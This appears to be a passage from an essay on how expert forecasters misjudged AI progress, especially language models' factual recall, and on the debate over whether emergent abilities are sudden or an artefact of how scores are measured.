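After correcting for random guessing, the estimated share of answers that the best model knew was about 25% at the start, when its score was 44%. The forecasters' predicted score of 57.1% implies a rise to 43%, but the share actually rose to 57%. These shares are rough because models can often rule out some options. Many MMLU questions also require reasoning, so the forecast error doesn't show how much of the unexpected gain came from stored facts.

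The forecasters' error might be due to the novelty of such questions. Alexander also cites evidence from Metaculus, a website that scores thousands of forecasts, that AI is somewhat harder to predict than other subjects. Vasco Grilo compared 1,373 Metaculus forecasts with a simple statistical rule. The forecasters beat the rule on the 56 AI questions, but their advantage was about 70% as large as on all questions together. The AI questions may have been harder, or the forecasters may have known less about AI.

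### The forecasts of 2026

The clearest recent test of whether forecasters have learned from such errors concerns software tasks, which are a poor substitute for factual questions but have a numerical score. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert needs for them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what three groups expected, including superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of prediction.

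| Group | Longest task by the end of 2026 | Year when AI can do 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when it opened, but on May 8 METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year, and the increase was 84% of the gain that experts expected. The record can't go down, and developers have released much stronger models since May, so all three medians will almost certainly prove too low.

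This is one question in one survey, and forecasters may have done better on others. But it provides no evidence that forecasters have learned from experience to stop underestimating progress on benchmarks.

### Do experts always give the same number of years?

Alexander suggests that the same survey worked so well in 2016 and so badly in 2022 because respondents may choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard but solvable problem, whatever the date. Someone who always says "six years" would have named 2022 in 2016 and been right, then named 2028 in 2022 and been wrong. The idea comes from Platt's Law, a joke that human-level AI is always about 30 years away.

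The surveys offer a test of this explanation. If researchers kept predicting the same date, their forecasts would not have changed between 2016 and 2022, whereas if they kept predicting the same number of years away, every forecast would have slipped by six years. The median slip across the 32 milestones was three years, so Alexander concludes that the truth is about halfway between the two.

But few individual milestones were near the middle, as a count of Alexander's figures shows.

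| Change in the predicted date, 2016 to 2022 | Milestones |
|---|---|
| Earlier, or later by no more than one year | 13 |
| Later by 2 to 4.5 years | 7 |
| Later by 5 years or more | 12 |

The question-answering milestones are split the same way. The date for open-ended questions slipped by one year, while the dates for factoid questions and questions with no definite answer slipped by 5.5 and 6 years.

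A preference for round numbers explains much of this. The median forecast was ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones in 2016, and five years for 16 of them in 2022. A five-year forecast in 2022 gives a date of 2027. If the 2016 forecast was ten years, the date moved only from 2026 to 2027 and looks nearly stable. If it was five years, the date moved from 2021 to 2027, and the milestone seems to have stayed the same distance away.

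Shortening a forecast from ten years to five is about right after six years. The mistake was to forecast five years for tasks that AI could already do or was about to do. Even the shortest median in 2022 was two years, for the video game Angry Birds. Respondents seem to have been reluctant to say that a milestone was imminent, and they may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something AI had already achieved. That assumption can't explain their answers about question answering if ChatGPT was the first system to meet those milestones.

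The constant-distance explanation fits forecasts of human-level AI less well. The surveys asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people and, separately, when they would be able to do every job. The table compares the combined forecasts with those respondents would have given if they had placed each milestone as many years away as in 2016.

| 50% chance of AI doing | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
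|---|---|---|---|
| Every task: forecast | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every task: same distance as in 2016 | 2061 | 2067 | 2068 |
| Every job: forecast | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Every job: same distance as in 2016 | 2138 | 2144 | 2145 |

The forecast date for tasks hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The date for jobs moved later by far more than six years, then moved 48 years earlier. The changes in both forecasts can't be explained by researchers holding to a fixed date or always predicting a fixed number of years ahead. The questions about tasks and jobs ought to give similar dates, so the huge gap between them suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and were easily swayed by the wording.

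The experts of 2026 may have had a similar difficulty with METR's measure. They expected the longest task to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, a factor of 2.3, in about eight months. Yet they expected growth from 3.4 to 8 hours, a factor of 2.4, to take until 2030. They may have had good reasons to predict a sudden slowdown, for instance that long tasks give a model more chances to make a mistake. Or they may have chosen 2030 because it sounded like a sensible date for something difficult.

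## What kinds of surprise the cases show

The errors in the expert surveys were mostly about dates. People could also misjudge whether a language model had an ability at all, or how strong that ability was. The table lists each model's result beside what someone had written before the result was known.

| Model | Published | Recall measured | Written beforehand | Result | Form of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
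| BERT | October 2018 | September 2019 | Regular language models "would not be able to generate factual text" (June 2019) | 32.3% of Wikidata facts, close to an extracted knowledge base | Kind, but only for the firmest skeptics |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | February 2019 | More text and a bigger model would hardly give a good store of knowledge (2016) | 4.1% on Natural Questions | None |
| T5 | October 2019 | February 2020 | Retrieval is "vital" for answering questions (November 2018) | 34.5% on Natural Questions, level with some search systems of 2019 | Degree, less so once repeated questions are removed |
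| GPT-3 | May 2020 | May 2020 | No number | 71.2% on TriviaQA, 29.9% on Natural Questions | Impossible to score |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 2022 | Best MMLU score of 57.1% by June 2022 | 67.5% | Degree |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | No direct test against experts | AI beats experts on factoid questions in 2026 or 2027 (summer 2022) | Judges dated the milestone to 2022 | Date, if the judges are right |
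| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 2026 | Practical scale won't reach far into rare facts (December 2022) | Encodes 94.5% of facts from little-read Wikipedia pages | Degree |

BERT is the only case in which researchers had flatly denied the ability in print. Their denial applies only loosely to BERT, because the KGLM researchers were writing about models that predict the next word, whereas BERT fills in missing words. GPT-2's score of 4.1% matched the pessimistic expectations of 2016. GPT-3 made a far bigger impression than either, but the debate about it contains no earlier numerical prediction that its trivia score could contradict.

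The errors are clearest for Chinchilla and ChatGPT because forecasters had predicted a specific score or year. Other systems may have surprised people more, but it is much harder to show that a vague expectation was wrong.

### Time between release and test

BERT had been public for about eleven months when Petroni and colleagues published their measurements of its factual recall. The gap between release and measurement was four months for T5, and there was no gap for GPT-2 because OpenAI reported its score in the paper that introduced it.

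Other models in the LAMA test had also been available for some time before Petroni and colleagues tested them. Transformer-XL dated from January 2019, and fairseq-fconv, a next-word model, dated from 2017. The 2017 model scored only 8.9% on the Wikidata facts, so a long delay before testing doesn't always mean that a large capability went unnoticed.

The test of BERT's factual knowledge came eleven months after the model's release. It required no training, only a list of facts, a template for each relation and a copy of the model, so cost can't explain the delay. A likelier reason is that researchers treated BERT as a starting point for fine-tuning and measured it on whatever task they had fine-tuned it for.

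The delay also changes how we should read the skeptics. When the KGLM paper stated in June 2019 that regular language models couldn't produce factual text, BERT had been available for eight months. The claim was about existing models as much as future ones, so someone could have tested it on BERT that week, and it would have looked too strong without any improvement in the models.

These delays are measured between publication dates, so they overstate how long the researchers themselves were unaware of the capabilities. GPT-2's delay of zero applies only to OpenAI, because outsiders could not yet test the large version.

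Ganguli and colleagues think such gaps in knowledge are normal, and that even a model's creators may be unaware of most of what it can do. As an example, they tested language models as recommendation systems, a use researchers had rarely studied with large models. Larger models made better recommendations, with very little adaptation.

### Abilities that small models lack

An untested ability is different from one a model doesn't have yet. Ganguli and colleagues described how a model's average prediction error falls smoothly while its score on a single task can jump suddenly. Four months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined these jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if large models have it and small ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' scores.

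The most instructive example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example in its prompt. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions, as BERT does. Chinchilla also failed, but PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, then scored above chance without that change in design.

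Wei and colleagues also sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests contributed by many researchers, by how scores changed with model size. The table shows how many tasks are in each of their lists.

| Pattern as models grow | Tasks | Examples that involve facts |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise | 58 | Wikidata questions, general knowledge, chemical elements |
| Near chance, then a clear rise | 67 | Hindu knowledge, misconceptions |
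| No model above chance | 45 | Misconceptions, in Russian |
| Too noisy, unrelated to size, or otherwise unclassifiable | 40 | |

Tests of knowledge appear in all three main groups, so a test's subject doesn't determine the shape of its curve. On plain recall, however, the evidence is fairly consistent. Wei and colleagues describe GPT-3's TriviaQA curve as smooth and predictable. Its scores on three-digit addition make a striking contrast:

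| GPT-3 version | Three-digit addition, % | TriviaQA with examples, % |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters | under 1 | 42.3 |
| 13 billion | 8 | 57.5 |
| 175 billion | 80 | 71.2 |

MMLU seems to be an exception. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion scored far better. Wei and colleagues thought this might mean that answering knowledge questions on many subjects requires a model above a certain size.

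The TriviaQA results make that unlikely as a general rule. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 answered half of the trivia questions correctly, so it had stored many facts, but models of its size did about as well on MMLU as they would have by guessing. Some of what appeared at the threshold was probably the ability to follow and reason about long multiple-choice questions. Stored knowledge must also have mattered, because the biggest jumps were in the humanities and social sciences and the smallest in science and mathematics.

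Wei and colleagues also suggest that to answer closed-book questions, a model may need enough parameters to hold the whole compressed knowledge base. This would produce a threshold only if a model got no credit until it could hold every fact, but a model with room for a tenth of the facts can answer a tenth of the questions.

### How a score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a model gets each word of an answer right with probability *p*, and the answer has *L* words. If the words are independent, the chance of an exact match is

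$$\text{exact match}\approx p^{L}$$

| Accuracy per word | Exact match, four-word answer | Average number of correct words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 41% | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 3.6 |

The last column rises in step with the model's per-word accuracy, while exact match stays near zero and then rises sharply. With only 100 test questions, the model in the top row would most likely score zero, and a researcher might conclude that it couldn't do the task at all.

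Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four sizes of GPT-3. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, performance improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. When they kept the strict score but added test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the jumps Wei and colleagues had identified in BIG-Bench appeared under just two scores, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only when the right option ranks first. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench tasks use those scores, since they are the obvious choice for any test with fixed answers.

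The formula fits sums better than names. Each digit of a sum is a fresh opportunity for error, but a model that has written "Sir Cloudesley" will hardly ever miss "Shovell". Take a four-word name whose first word the model gets right half the time, with each later word right 99% of the time (these numbers are made up). Exact match is then

$$0.5\times 0.99^{3}\approx 0.49$$

and not 6%. This is probably one reason why recall rose gradually even under exact match. In LAMA the answer is a single token, so length can't distort the score at all.

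A single fact can still flip from wrong to right as models grow, because the correct word either ranks first or doesn't. But different facts flip at different model sizes, and a test averages over thousands of them, so the score rises more gradually. Li's results on rare facts are consistent with this. Accuracy rose by up to 30 points per tenfold increase in size within one tier of obscurity, but by only about 16 on average.

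### Jumps that survive a change of score

The metric argument doesn't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. They had also found that the probability of the right answer improved in small models whose accuracy was still at chance. This second finding supports Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, but it gave no way to predict when accuracy would rise sharply.

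Schaeffer and colleagues had made jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappear by switching to the Brier score, the squared error used earlier for forecasters. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) object that a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions.

On a two-option test where each option is correct half the time, a model that always gives the first option a probability of 0.9 has an average squared error of (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41. A model that always gives it 0.5 has an error of 0.25. The second model's error is much lower, but neither model can tell which answer is right. A smooth curve on this measure may therefore reflect a model becoming less overconfident while it is still guessing.

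Du and colleagues found that some jumps persist on continuous measures and occur when the pre-training loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions, falls to a certain level. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports a similar pattern in six tasks, where accuracy rose sharply once perplexity fell below 8. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely tokens. In the larger models, the gap in probability between right and wrong options also began to widen at that point. Twelve other tasks improved gradually.

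*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. A smooth underlying curve is also little help to someone who needs the whole sum, since three correct digits out of four are useless. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a more reasonable standard, treating a claimed jump as stronger if it survives changes of metric, prompt and subset of questions, and if a mechanism explains it. The gradual rise of recall meets at least part of that standard, since it appears on all three question sets that Brown and colleagues used, and on TriviaQA both with and without examples in the prompt.

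### Unplanned without being sudden

People use "emergent" both for sharp jumps in ability and for abilities that nobody trained a model to have. Krakauer and colleagues separate the two meanings, and factual recall shows why the distinction is useful. Developers did not set out to make BERT and GPT-2 store facts, yet recall in GPT-3 grew steadily with model size.

Some evidence suggests that models can learn facts suddenly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites work by Gu and colleagues in which fact learning changed sharply with model size and the mix of training data, even on a continuous measure. Zucchet and colleagues found that models' progress paused during training before they learned anything about individuals. Both results are compatible with GPT-3's smooth curve if models tend to learn facts of similar frequency together. Facts on the web range from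 extremely common to extremely rare, so models would learn them at many different points.

Describing factual recall as "not trained for" needs qualification, because the training rewarded it even though the developers had not planned for it. BERT's training penalized it whenever it failed to fill in a missing birthplace, and LAMA tests for birthplaces in the same fill-in-the-blank form. T5 is an even weaker example of a capability that was not trained for, since Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned it on questions and, in some versions, trained it specifically to restore missing names and dates.

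Krakauer and colleagues would not call this emergence. They want evidence that a model has formed a simpler internal description that it uses to produce the behavior, much as a few equations can describe a fluid without tracking every molecule. They add that claims of emergence become weaker the more information about the world language contains. Recall of arbitrary facts is an especially poor candidate, because facts like the randomly chosen birth cities of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people can't be derived from any shorter description.

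*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work by Lu and colleagues, who attribute apparently emergent abilities to a combination of the model's memory, its linguistic knowledge, and its ability to use examples in a prompt. On that account, stored facts help produce the later surprises.

### Forecasting an ability that has a name

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Gunner Levi Howe tried to predict when induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text, would appear during training. For example, if "Anya Forger" has appeared once in the text, the model should predict "Forger" after the next "Anya". Induction suits this kind of test because it appears abruptly. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer went through such an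 abrupt change early in training.

Induction also has a known precursor, an attention component that looks back at the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random starting point. The models formed the precursor in almost the same order as they developed induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). The precursor gave a median warning of 975 training steps, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs just as well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

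Howe then set out to break the rule. In an artificial language where looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons, the precursor formed in all ten runs in which Howe had blocked induction, so the rule gave ten false alarms. Requiring an early sign in the model's behavior as well removed them. The fixed gap of 975 steps failed too. When Howe halved the learning rate, which makes each training adjustment smaller, the gap more than doubled. What held up was a proportion:

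$$t_{\text{ability}}\approx 1.19\times t_{\text{warning}}$$

If the warning comes at step 5,000, induction should appear at around step 5,950, with a range of 5,550 to 6,800. In a blind test at a new learning rate, induction appeared within the predicted range in all five runs.

No one had this kind of forecast for BERT or GPT-3. But it covers one ability in very small models, and Howe acknowledges that most worrying abilities have no known precursor. Developers of the largest models also have only one training run to watch and no blocked runs to compare it with.

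The method doesn't help with abilities that nobody has thought of. To use it on factual recall in 2018, a researcher would first have had to suspect that BERT could recall facts, and to write a test for this. Running that test on BERT would then have been quicker than looking for a precursor.

The approach might add something for a model still in training, now that recall is a named capability. Zucchet and colleagues found that certain attention patterns form during the pause before a model learns facts about individuals, so those patterns could be the warning sign. Models trained on text with the names replaced, like those of Cohen and colleagues, could serve as blocked runs. It is not yet known whether the timing would be regular enough to forecast from.

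### Hindsight, foresight and failed expectations

Factual recall is a famous case because it worked. Failures, such as those at sudoku, are rarely written about. Anyone who collects surprises by looking back at successes will therefore find that people underestimated AI, whatever the true balance of errors. The 45 BIG-Bench tasks on which every model performed at chance in 2022 help correct this bias. They make up about a quarter of the 170 tasks with a clear pattern.

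Milestones that someone listed in advance are a fairer sample. Levermore found that forecasts for the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey had no strong overall bias toward dates that were too early or too late. This is evidence against treating the recall episode as typical. The later forecasts for MMLU and software tasks were too low, but there are few of them, and people may remember them because the results were surprising.

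Language models also failed at some kinds of recall. BERT recalled almost no birth dates, and most of the language models tested in LAMA did worse on Wikidata facts than always guessing the same answer for a given relation. Someone who had tested only ELMo would have concluded that the skeptics were right.

The objection that some people expected BERT's recall is stronger, at least as to whether the ability existed. Jozefowicz and colleagues had made the claim in 2016, and even *Barack's Wife Hillary*, the KGLM paper, granted that language models have some "basic knowledge". But neither said how many facts a model would get right, which anyone deciding whether to replace a database would have needed to know.

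Many of the abilities that failed to appear were only late. The 45 flat tasks include Python programming and multi-step arithmetic, both routine for current models. Wei and colleagues called such tasks "prime candidates for future emergence". They were right about these two, although they gave no dates and later models also had other kinds of training.

A better example of disappointment is Petroni and colleagues' suggestion that language models might one day replace some knowledge bases. Models now recall far more facts than BERT did, but people still keep databases for facts they need to trace to a source or correct, and AI assistants search those databases.
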